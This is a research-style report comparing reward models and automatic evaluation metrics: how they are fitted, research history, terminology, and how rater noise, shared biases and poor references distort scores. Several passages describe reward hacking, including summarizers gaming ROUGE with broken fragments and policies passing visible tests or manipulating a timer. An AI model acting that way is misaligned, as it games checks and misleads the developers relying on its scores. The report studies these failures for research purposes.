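# Shared failure modes of reward models and automatic evaluation metrics

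## What reward models and evaluation metrics are and how they are built

Reward models and automatic evaluation metrics are programs that score the quality of another system's output, most often text from a language model, such as a translation, a summary, or an answer to a question. Developers use a reward model's scores to train the system and a metric's scores to measure how good it has become. In this report, *scorer* means either one.

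Reward models and evaluation metrics both stand in for human judges. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) still regard human evaluation as the most reliable way to assess a translation system, but new systems appear every month, and human studies are too expensive and slow to keep pace. Training needs even more judgments, because the system generates new outputs at every step and each needs a score. So developers usually collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a model to them and use it to score everything else. Some metrics, including the most widely used one, apply a fixed rule instead.

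A reward model takes a prompt (the user's request) and one response, and returns a single number. The training algorithm uses that number to make the model being trained, called the *policy*, more or less likely to produce such responses.

An evaluation metric takes an output and something to compare it with, and returns a number. For a translation, the comparison may be with the source sentence, a *reference* (a human-written translation), or both. Researchers usually average these numbers over a test set to compare systems. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) treats reward models and evaluation metrics as two forms of the same thing, although the research communities that build them seldom cite each other.

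### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Much of what people want from a language model cannot be checked against a correct answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chat model, and asks which is better. A rater may struggle to score either poem but can usually pick the better one. Reward-model data therefore consist mostly of *preference pairs*, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

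To build the scorer, developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into one number, r. Fitting r to the pairs requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers a to b is a's share of their combined strength, p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If we write each strength as e^r, this becomes

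P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. The gradient of each pair's loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no further influence on training.

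The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the data also do not fix a common zero point across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. It notes that the Bradley-Terry model gives a simple loss, but does not claim that the model captures every source of variation in preferences. The model has a single scale of strength and treats disagreement between raters as noise around it.

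Raters often record how strongly they prefer a response, but developers usually keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 2 team kept the strength of preference by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss. With ratings of 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and the gap then had to exceed 3 before the probability in the loss passed one half. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its benefit shrank at larger scale. The number of pairs can also overstate how much independent data a data set contains. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the data as though they were independent.

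### Building a metric

The oldest metrics still in wide use count the words that a candidate text shares with a reference text. BLEU measures precision, the fraction of the candidate's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, which is common in summarization, measures recall, the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate.

An example input from Juraska and colleagues shows how this works. The British reference translation of a Czech sentence is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave", and the candidate differs only in writing "draft". Nine of the ten words match, so single-word precision and recall are both 0.9, and seven of the nine two-word runs match. If we cut the candidate off after "draft", precision is still high at 6/7, but recall drops to 6/10. BLEU has a brevity penalty for such cases. Word-level precision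 and recall give "draft" no more credit than they would give "ghost". The metric chrF compares runs of characters, so it gives partial credit for the letters the two spellings share. Its variant chrF++ also compares single words and word pairs.

These rules take little computation and are easy to apply to a new task, and researchers have relied on them heavily. In their systematic review, *Text Generation*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found BLEU in 69 of the reviewed papers from 2017 to 2023, ROUGE in 46, and BLEURT, a metric fitted to human ratings, in four. But most data sets supply a single reference, so a good output in different words gets a low score. BERTScore compares words through the numerical vectors that a pretrained language model assigns to them in context, so synonyms count as close, but it uses no human ratings.

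Learned regression metrics are the metrics that most resemble reward models. As with reward models, developers start from a pretrained language model and make it output one number, but they train it to match a human's rating of the text being scored. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) gives mean squared error as a typical loss. A prediction of 70 for a translation that a rater marked 80 has a squared error of 100. BLEURT and COMET are regression metrics. BLEURT takes a candidate translation and a reference as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*).

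The loss affects what a score means. If a metric's predictions are all ten points too high, the squared error rises even if every pair of outputs is in the right order, while the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. A regression metric's scale is therefore tied to the ratings it is trained on, provided those ratings keep a stable meaning.

Translation research has two main sources of such ratings. In *direct assessment*, raters who are mostly not professional translators score each translation from 0 to 100. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework (MQM), professional translators label each error with a category and a severity. Each error carries a penalty, generally 1 if minor and 5 if major, and the score is the sum of the penalties. A translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and lower is better. MQM gives much more detailed information but covers far fewer languages.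 Most of this material comes from the shared tasks at WMT, the yearly machine translation conference. In WMT data, Juraska and colleagues count nearly 50 language pairs with direct assessment and seven with MQM.

Google's MetricX-25 starts from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model. The team first trained it on direct-assessment ratings, then on an equal mixture of direct-assessment and MQM data. They also added synthetic bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because real submissions to WMT contain too few of these for a metric to learn from.

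MetricX-25 can score a translation with or without a reference translation. Translation researchers call scoring without one *quality estimation*, and it is the only option once a system is in use, since nobody has yet translated the user's text. Juraska and colleagues ran the same trained model both ways on data from 2024 and measured how often it ordered two translations as human raters had, ties included. Without the reference, agreement fell from 55.5 to 54.8 percent for English to German and from 57.7 to 56.7 percent for Japanese to Chinese, but rose from 69.1 to 69.3 percent for English to Spanish. The figures come from a single training run, so differences this small may be partly due to chance. Gehrmann reads the wider literature as showing that metrics without references have improved a great deal but still trail those with them.

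Like a reward model, a quality-estimation metric takes an input text and an output and returns a number. The two can also be fitted by the same method. *Remedy* (2025), for example, presents a translation metric fitted to human preferences by reward modeling.

### LLM judges

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs, typically without training it on ratings for that task. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. The prompt contains a user's question and two answers. The judge must compare the answers briefly, then choose the first, the second or a tie. It must also disregard the answers' order and length.

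Fernandes and colleagues tried two other formats on translations. In one, they prompted a model for a score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). In the other, AutoMQM, they prompted it for a list of major and minor errors, and a fixed rule added up the penalties as in MQM. AutoMQM has the advantage that a developer can see which errors lowered a score.

LLM judges fall between reward models and metrics because the same prompt can serve as either. Developers can use a judge's verdicts to rank systems on a leaderboard or to label preference pairs for training a reward model. They also use verdicts directly as rewards. Gehrmann notes that prompted scoring against rubrics (lists of specific criteria for an answer) was important in training Google's Gemini 2.5, alongside learned reward models.

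### How a score steers outputs

The simplest way to use a scorer is *best-of-n* sampling. The model generates n responses to a prompt, the scorer rates each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. This method doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires generating n responses for every answer.

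*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* also selects from a pool of candidates but needs a metric that compares two texts. The system scores each candidate against all the others, treating them as references, and returns the candidate with the highest average score. For example, if the metric gives 0.8 for candidates A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C, then A averages 0.70, B 0.55 and C 0.45, so the system returns A. The idea is that a text close to many other plausible outputs is unlikely to be badly wrong. With 100 candidates, MBR decoding needs 9,900 comparisons, counting each direction separately, while best-of-n needs 100 scores.

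Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with new responses from the updated policy. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers keep a frozen copy of it from before this stage and subtract a penalty for the distance between the two. The distance is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy and π₀(y|x) its probability under the frozen copy. Training then tries to maximize

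average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy generates some response four times as often as the frozen copy would, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39, and with β at 0.1 this response loses about 0.14 points of reward.

Lambert derives the policy that would maximize this objective exactly, which gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β). If two responses' scores differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73 percent of choices go to the better-scoring one. If the frozen copy also generates the two equally often, the optimal policy with β at 1 generates the better-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other, the same 73 to 27 split. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000 to one, so a preference that more than a quarter of choices would contradict becomes a near certainty. Training only approximates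 this optimum, but the arithmetic shows why small errors in a score can have large effects once a policy is optimized against it.

Metrics can also replace the reward model in training. Yan and colleagues used a related method, *minimum risk training*, to fine-tune translation models on six metrics. The model generates candidate translations, twelve in their set-up, and training shifts probability towards those that the metric scores highly.

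### Where the two kinds really differ

Metrics and reward models differ mainly in scope. A metric usually serves one task and often one aspect of quality, such as whether the claims in a summary follow from the article. Gehrmann argues that such aspects need clear and standardized definitions, so that a score means the same thing in different organizations. The reward model of a general assistant has to handle code, letters and medical questions. It must also reflect whether the assistant was right to refuse a request, which depends on the application and the developer's policies. Such reward models transfer poorly between organizations, and Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks can usefully compare them.

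Metrics also typically return scores on a continuous scale, while much reward-model work, including its benchmarks, concerns only which of two outputs is better. But reward models that score against rubrics are becoming more like metrics, with separate criteria that each need a definition. Gehrmann nevertheless wants the two fields to share methods without merging, because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

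## How two research communities formed and what each calls the same things

Researchers tuned translation systems to raise their metric scores long before anyone built a reward model for a chatbot. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) calls this standard practice in statistical translation, the approach that preceded neural networks, and cites a 2003 paper for it.

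### Training text generators on metrics

Neural networks at first made it harder to train text generators directly on evaluation metrics. Developers train a neural text generator to predict each next word of a human-written text, and they need a loss whose gradient shows which way to change each weight. BLEU and ROUGE count matching words, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the output and the score unchanged, which provides no useful gradient.

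*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes two problems with next-word training. The first, which it calls *exposure bias*, is that the model always sees the correct preceding words during training but has to continue from its own at test time, so early errors build up. The second is that the training loss applies to single words, while BLEU and ROUGE apply to whole texts.

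Reinforcement learning deals with both. The model writes a complete text, and the text's BLEU or ROUGE score becomes the reward. The algorithm then makes the chosen words more probable if the reward is above an estimated average and less probable if it is below. This requires only the score, not the metric's gradient. A model with random weights would almost never write anything worth rewarding, because it chooses each word from a vocabulary of about 10,000. So Ranzato and colleagues began with next-word training and gradually switched to reinforcement learning, first for the last two or three words of each text and then for progressively longer endings.

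Scores rose on all three of their tasks. For news headlines, ROUGE-2 (the recall of two-word sequences) rose from 13.01 to 16.22. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 for German-to-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 for image captions. But the headline model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.80, below the 8.16 of the model without reinforcement learning. Training on BLEU instead raised that score to 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues took this as evidence that developers should optimize the metric they will use at test time. It could equally mean that part of each gain came from output patterns that one metric rewards and the other penalizes. Their main results include only automatic scores, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

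Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained summarizers on 287,113 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected human ratings of the summaries. At each training step, the model wrote two summaries of an article, one by drawing words at random according to their probabilities and one by always taking the most probable word. Training made the randomly drawn summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score, and less probable otherwise. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with the reference summary. The team compared three versions of the model on 100 test articles, and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

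| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Weighted sum of both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE score was by far the hardest to read. Its most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. Its summary of one motor-racing report contained "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, against 41.58 for the next-word version. These fragments can contain words that also occur in the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize incomplete sentences. The team also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length, and many broke off abruptly.

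The mixed version did better than next-word prediction alone on every measure, so adding the ROUGE reward helped. But in the abstract of their 2018 paper, Paulus and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then higher-quality summaries in human evaluation, without making clear that these results come from different versions. Raters found the version that scored 41.16 the least readable and gave the good ratings to the mixed version.

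Some researchers responded by adding rewards to ROUGE. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added one for covering the most important information and one for entailment, or whether one text logically follows from another. Human raters found its summaries more relevant and more readable than an earlier system's. Others looked for a better metric. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) proposed new metrics to use as rewards, because ROUGE favors similar wording and takes too little account of fluency.

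Metrics fitted to human ratings seemed to offer a solution. *BLEURT* (2020) reported the best results up to then on three years of the WMT metrics shared task, in which organizers test metrics against human ratings. Shu and colleagues then used BLEURT as a reward. Gehrmann sees this sequence, in which researchers first validate a metric and then train on it, as a clear path from one field to the other.

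Shu and colleagues had mixed results when they fine-tuned translation systems for four language pairs. BLEURT scores rose by 11 to 80 percent, but BLEU fell for three of the four pairs, with the largest drop, from 28.81 to 20.75, for Japanese to English. For three pairs, crowd workers compared 50 translations from the new system with the original system's. They preferred the new system's coverage of the source in 23 percent of cases and the original's in 17 percent. The split was 24 to 22 for adequacy, meaning how relevant the translation is to the original text, and 21 to 21 for fluency. The rest were ties. Shu and colleagues conclude that adequacy and coverage tended to improve, but the lead in adequacy was only about three translations out of at most 150.

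For Japanese, raters split almost evenly between the two systems, so the loss of eight BLEU points did not correspond to a visible collapse in quality. Shu and colleagues also constructed an example in which changing only a rare surname moved the BLEURT score considerably, although the two translations were about equally good.

### Reward models before language

Reward modeling began in a different setting, reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that nobody could write as a formula. People without special expertise compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, and the agent learned from their choices. It learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots with feedback on less than 1 percent of its interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new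 and complex behaviors.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that an Atari game has a true score. Researchers could hide the score from the agent, train it on preferences, and then use the score to check how well it played. They could even simulate the human judge by using the score to decide which of two segments was better. A translation has no built-in score, so metrics researchers have never had this advantage and have always had to judge their metrics by human ratings, which contain errors.

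*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the approach into a general research program. A reward model learns from a user what the agent should achieve, and the agent separately learns how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. The program assumes that for many tasks people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. Its long-term aim was to train agents for tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, with other agents helping to evaluate the results. Metrics researchers had the more modest aim of comparing existing systems.

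Leike and colleagues named BLEU and two scores for generated images as poor proxies for real performance that lead to degenerate results when developers optimize them directly. They saw this as an example of the problem that reward modeling should solve, and proposed learning the objective from the user instead.

Reward modeling reached language through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains a policy on it. Gehrmann finds little trace of metrics research in this work. OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization compared ROUGE with its own preference data but used neither the newer metrics of meaning nor existing collections of human preferences. The 2022 InstructGPT paper cites a few earlier studies on training text generators by reinforcement learning in one sentence on related work, so Gehrmann slightly overstates the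 gap in saying that it cites none.

Ignorance of each other's work cannot fully explain why the two communities stayed separate. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote OpenAI's summarization paper, had also co-written a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning for text generation. The tasks had also changed, because BLEU and ROUGE need a reference text and a general assistant receives requests for which nobody has written one.

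### How separate the fields are

In October 2025 Gehrmann tried to measure the separation. For each year from 2021 to 2025, he collected up to 300 papers each on evaluation metrics, reward models and LLM judges from the Semantic Scholar database. He then classified the papers they cite, about 10,000 a year for each field, by keywords. A cited paper counted as metrics research if its title or abstract contained "metric" or "metrics", as reward-model research if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy", and as work on LLM judges if it contained "judge".

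Almost 40 percent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. For metrics papers the share was 15 to 20 percent, which Gehrmann attributes to the variety of the field, since a paper on summarization metrics also cites papers on summarization. Less than 10 percent of citations went from one field to another. The search returned only 8, 25 and 43 papers on LLM judges for the last three years, which Gehrmann considers too few for firm conclusions.

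He acknowledges that the keywords are crude. The abstract by Ranzato and colleagues contains "metric" but none of the reward words, so a reward-model paper that cites this early work on reinforcement learning for text would count as citing metrics research. The abstract by Shu and colleagues matches both fields. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) often uses "metric" to mean a distance between two reward functions. One such distance, EPIC, removes differences between the functions that do not affect behavior and then measures how strongly the remaining rewards correlate. Citations to such work may count as links to metrics research even though there is no link.

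Other errors have the opposite effect. Gehrmann left out the word "evaluation" because almost every paper evaluates something, so his count misses work on metrics that goes by that name. "Policy" and "reinforcement" match a great deal of research on games and robots, which probably inflates the 40 percent.

The citation shares also lack a baseline for chance. Suppose that one in twenty of the papers a reward-model researcher might reasonably cite is about metrics. Citing at random would then give 5 percent, and an observed share of 8 percent would be above chance, so a figure under 10 percent is not necessarily low. Comparing the two fields on the same keyword is more useful. "Metric" matches 15 to 20 percent of the citations in metrics papers and under 10 percent of those in reward-model papers, roughly a twofold gap. The gap for the reward words is at least about fourfold, though those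 words are so broad that the true gap could be smaller.

Gehrmann reports similar trends when he uses only the first 100 or 200 papers per year, but this checks only whether the trends depend on the sample, not whether they depend on the keywords. His count of publication venues is more independent evidence. Reward-model papers mostly cite work from machine learning conferences, while metrics papers spread their citations evenly over several fields. Reward-model papers also cite newer work, which in 2025 was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for metrics papers. A young and fast-growing field would cite newer work even if its members read widely.

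In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and reached a related conclusion, that researchers usually treat benchmark validity and AI alignment failures as separate subjects. This is their judgment about a wider division, and they did not count citations to support it. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that the fields are separate, but it doesn't reliably measure how far apart they are.

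### Two vocabularies

The two fields use different words for similar things because they have different origins. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues wrote that one can "game" a metric. Looking back, Gehrmann calls the same behavior reward hacking.

Gehrmann's history uses "exposure bias" for the mismatch between the training loss and the metric at test time, although Ranzato and colleagues had treated exposure bias and that mismatch as separate problems. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Mechanics of Reward Models in RLHF*, describe a further mismatch in RLHF, which they call *objective mismatch*. A reward model may improve on its own loss, or a policy on its reward, without improving the finished system.

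The two fields also have different names for testing their scorers. Metrics researchers call it *meta-evaluation* and have done it in yearly translation competitions since 2007, while reward-model researchers call it benchmarking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2025) presents a benchmark designed to predict how good a language model will be after training on a given reward model. The paper uses "metrics" to mean statistics about the reward model, yet another meaning of the word.

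| Reward-model research | Metrics research | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Gaming a metric | Reward hacking can include tampering with tests. People can game a metric without training on it, for instance by reporting only their best-scoring system. |
| Over-optimization | Overfitting to a metric | Over-optimization means that true quality falls. Overfitting may mean only that a gain does not appear on other measures. |
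| Gold reward | Human judgment | A larger reward model can supply the gold reward, and in a game the score itself does. |
| Reward-model benchmarking | Meta-evaluation | Meta-evaluation usually measures agreement with human ratings. Some reward-model benchmarks predict the result of training instead. |
| Objective mismatch | Loss-evaluation mismatch | The metrics term covers two objectives, a training loss and a metric. RLHF adds the reward model's own loss. |
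| Reference-free reward | Quality estimation | Quality estimation compares a translation with its source. An open-ended request has no text whose meaning the answer must preserve. |
| Rubric-based reward | Aspect-specific metric | A rubric can change from one prompt to the next. A metric applies the same aspect to a whole test set. |
| Verbosity bias | Length effect | A reward model picks up a preference for length from its data. ROUGE recall tends to rise with length because of its formula. |
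| Best-of-n sampling | Reranking | Translation systems often rerank the results of beam search, which keeps several partial sentences in play and tends to produce near-copies. Random samples vary more. |
| Oversensitivity | Tie handling | Oversensitivity is a fault in the scores. Tie handling is a procedure for testing or using them. |

The term "reward hacking" causes the most confusion, because reward-model researchers themselves use it for several things. Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish four mechanisms. A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, write code that passes the visible tests without solving the task, manipulate the environment that runs the test (for example, the timer), or neglect some aspect of quality that the score leaves out.

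These mechanisms need different remedies. A more accurate reward model may help against the exploitation of a learned score, but it won't prevent a policy from altering a timer. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore warn against counting them together in a single rate. They cite a tool-use benchmark in which exploits occurred in 0.6 percent of cases for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. The comparison covers one family of models and one set of tasks, and it doesn't estimate how often policies exploit reward models fitted to preferences. Ulurmak and Kurban ask researchers to report whether the model could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, who decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after the loophole was closed.

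The broken sentences in the ROUGE experiment fit best under neglected quality, since ROUGE does not measure readability. BLEURT's sensitivity to surnames would become a case of exploiting a learned score if a translation system began to output names that raise the score.

### A problem that both fields met

Researchers in both fields found the same problem with ties. A scorer with continuous output almost never gives two texts the same number, even when people see no difference in quality. Translation researchers noticed this when they compared metrics with human ratings, which contain many ties. Gehrmann expects the problem to grow in both fields as systems improve and their outputs become harder to tell apart. He cites a 2024 paper on translation metrics and a 2025 paper on reward models for procedures that handle ties.

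*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) studies the problem in reward models and calls it oversensitivity. Its experiments use a subset of RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark, in which a prompt can have several correct answers and has at least three wrong ones. If a user asks for a prime number below 10, for instance, 2, 3, 5 and 7 are equally correct, so a good scorer should separate them from 4 but not from each other. The researchers rescaled the scores for each prompt and treated gaps of up to 0.10 as ties, so 0.95 and 0.91 counted as equal. They then grouped similar rewards into clusters. For all four reward models tested, this improved the average of two measures, one for telling good answers from bad and one for leaving equally good answers together.

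In an evaluation, a meaningless gap between two scores can distort a ranking by placing one of two equally good outputs above the other. In training, it changes the policy. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 points makes one of two equally good answers 2.7 times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely at the start. *Discretizing Reward Models* notes that the right tolerance depends on how the training algorithm uses the rewards, a question that doesn't arise for a leaderboard metric. So even a reward-model researcher who knew the work on translation would have had to adapt it.

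It is much harder to show that the separation of the fields caused the repetition. The order of events fits equally well with a failure to pass on a known result and with each field meeting the problem when its own systems became good enough to produce many near-ties. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the later researchers had read and whether the earlier methods would have worked for them. Gehrmann also tested scorers from each field on a benchmark from the other. His results point to missed opportunities, but they do not show what researchers would have done if they had read more widely. A more direct test would count how often known mistakes recur in reward-model papers that cite metrics research and in similar papers that do not.

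## Errors that enter through human judgments and reference texts

Mistakes in human judgments and reference texts can carry over into the scores of reward models and metrics. The harm depends on the number of mistakes, but even more on whether they lean in the same direction.

### Random errors and shared leanings

Suppose that careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but a share e of the labels comes out reversed at random, for instance because raters misread an answer. A label can favor A because the rater preferred A and the label is right, or because the rater preferred B and the label is wrong. The probability of seeing a label for A is therefore

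p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With p at 0.9 and e at 0.2, this comes to 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to about 1.05, but A still scores higher. As long as e is below one half, the observed probability stays on the same side of one half as the true one, so with enough labels the fitted scores keep the correct order.

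Noise still shrinks large gaps more than small ones, which makes the size of a gap harder to interpret. A true preference of 0.6 appears as 0.56, which reduces the gap from 0.41 to 0.24, while a preference of 0.99 appears as 0.79, which reduces the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. Developers also need more labels when there is noise. In the first example, a majority of three independent labels favors A 97 percent of the time without noise and 83 percent of the time with it. Noise distorts metrics fitted by squared error less, because their best prediction is the average rating, which stays the same if rating errors average out to zero.

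Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that raters share. Suppose A is better by 0.5 points, but B sounds more assertive and raters unconsciously give it 1 point for that. They will choose B with probability σ(0.5), or 62 percent. The standard error of this estimate is about five percentage points with 100 labels and half a percentage point with 10,000, so the extra labels only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. Testing the scorer on further labels from the same raters will not expose the error either, because a scorer that has learned the bias will predict those labels well.

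### What agreement between raters can establish

If two raters each make random errors at rate e on pairs with one right answer, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of 0.2 gives 68 percent agreement. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, cites agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent for comparison. If all the disagreement were random error, raters would be getting 15 to 28 percent of labels wrong, so an error rate of 0.2 is realistic.

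On 300 randomly chosen samples, *TaP* reports agreement of nearly 80 percent between human annotators and more than 90 percent between language models. The higher agreement doesn't establish that the models are more accurate, because judges with the same bias also agree often, and language models trained on similar data may well share biases.

Raters also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared individual raters' scores on similar prompts in two preference data sets, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The typical rater was routinely inconsistent, so removing a few careless raters would not eliminate the problem. Some of the differences may be justified, however, because the prompts were not identical.

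### Crowd ratings against professional error annotation

Translation research gives some of the clearest evidence of how much the choice of raters matters. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated translations from the 2020 WMT competition, using 1,418 segments (mostly sentences) from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. It compared ten sets of translations for each language pair, including three human sets for English to German and two for Chinese to English. Three professional translators from a pool of six marked the errors in every segment under MQM, with the whole document in view.

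In the original WMT direct assessments, researchers and translators rated the German translations, and crowd workers rated the English ones by comparing them with a reference. Freitag and colleagues also collected simple scores from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and a second pool of six professionals, to separate the effect of the raters from that of the method.

The WMT and MQM ratings produced very different rankings. One human translation into German came last of ten in the WMT ratings but third under MQM, ahead of every machine system. For Chinese to English, WMT rated only one of the two human translations and placed it last of nine, while MQM placed it second of ten. A machine system from DiDi fell from second under WMT to ninth under MQM.

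Much of the change seems to come from the raters. On the same 0-to-6 scale, crowd workers ranked that human translation from Chinese seventh, and professionals ranked it second. The professionals' scores averaged three ratings per segment, compared with one from the crowd, so some of the difference may be random noise. But noise alone doesn't easily explain the low rank of the German translation, which linguists had produced by paraphrasing an existing translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers share a preference for literal translations that are easy to check.

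*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd ratings used older and weaker translation systems, so crowd ratings may have been good enough only for those systems. It also argues that raters who see isolated sentences cannot detect errors that depend on the surrounding text.

The professional raters also differed in strictness. Among the Chinese-to-English raters, the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient gave 3.50. Rater bias distorts a ranking when it favors some systems over others. These differences did little harm to the ranking because each rater scored all ten versions of the same documents, so a strict rater was strict with every system.

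Freitag and colleagues chose to treat MQM scores as ground truth, and different penalties for major and minor errors could change those scores somewhat. But the second pool of professionals, who did not mark errors, ranked the systems in almost the same order. The two methods agreed much less on individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5.

The new ratings also changed how good automatic metrics appeared to be. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings of the systems are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When MQM replaced the WMT ratings, the average tau between metrics and human ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese to English. Almost every metric agreed with MQM better than the WMT ratings did, and the ranking of the metrics changed completely. These averages rest on few systems (seven for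 German), and only the German correlations were statistically significant on average. When the team added human translations to the German comparison, the average fell to 0.12, because the metrics, unlike the professionals, did not score them above the machine systems.

### Poor references

Reference texts can contain errors. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues of XSum, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. The study found that 76.9 percent of the summaries contained at least one hallucinated word, meaning one that the article does not support. A system that includes only what the article supports loses ROUGE points for leaving such words out.

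To measure the effect of bad references, Gigant and colleagues took 12 systems' summaries of scientific papers and replaced a growing share of the references, each with three random sentences from its paper. As the share grew, ROUGE-1 agreed less with the human ranking of the systems. Combining ROUGE-1 with a metric that needs no reference made it more robust to the altered references. This second metric scores a summary higher for containing the source's most distinctive words and phrases. With the original references, the combination raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.59 to 0.80 on news but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.85 on government reports.

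References without factual errors can also distort a metric if they share a style. Human translators tend to follow the sentence structure of the source, so a literal machine translation matches their wording more often. Gigant and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Freitag, Grangier and Caswell in which paraphrasing the references made BLEU scores much lower but improved their correlation with human judgment. The same paraphrasing method produced the German translation that WMT raters had put last. Raters and references thus both favored literal translations, so agreement between them could make both look more reliable than they were.

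A reference may also be worse than the outputs that developers compare with it, and similarity to it is then a doubtful measure of quality. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) mixed existing reference texts with outputs from four language models. Crowd workers gave the references an average of 3.62 out of 5, third among the five sources, and marked factual errors in 8.3 percent of them, the highest rate of any source.

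### Assertive answers hide factual errors

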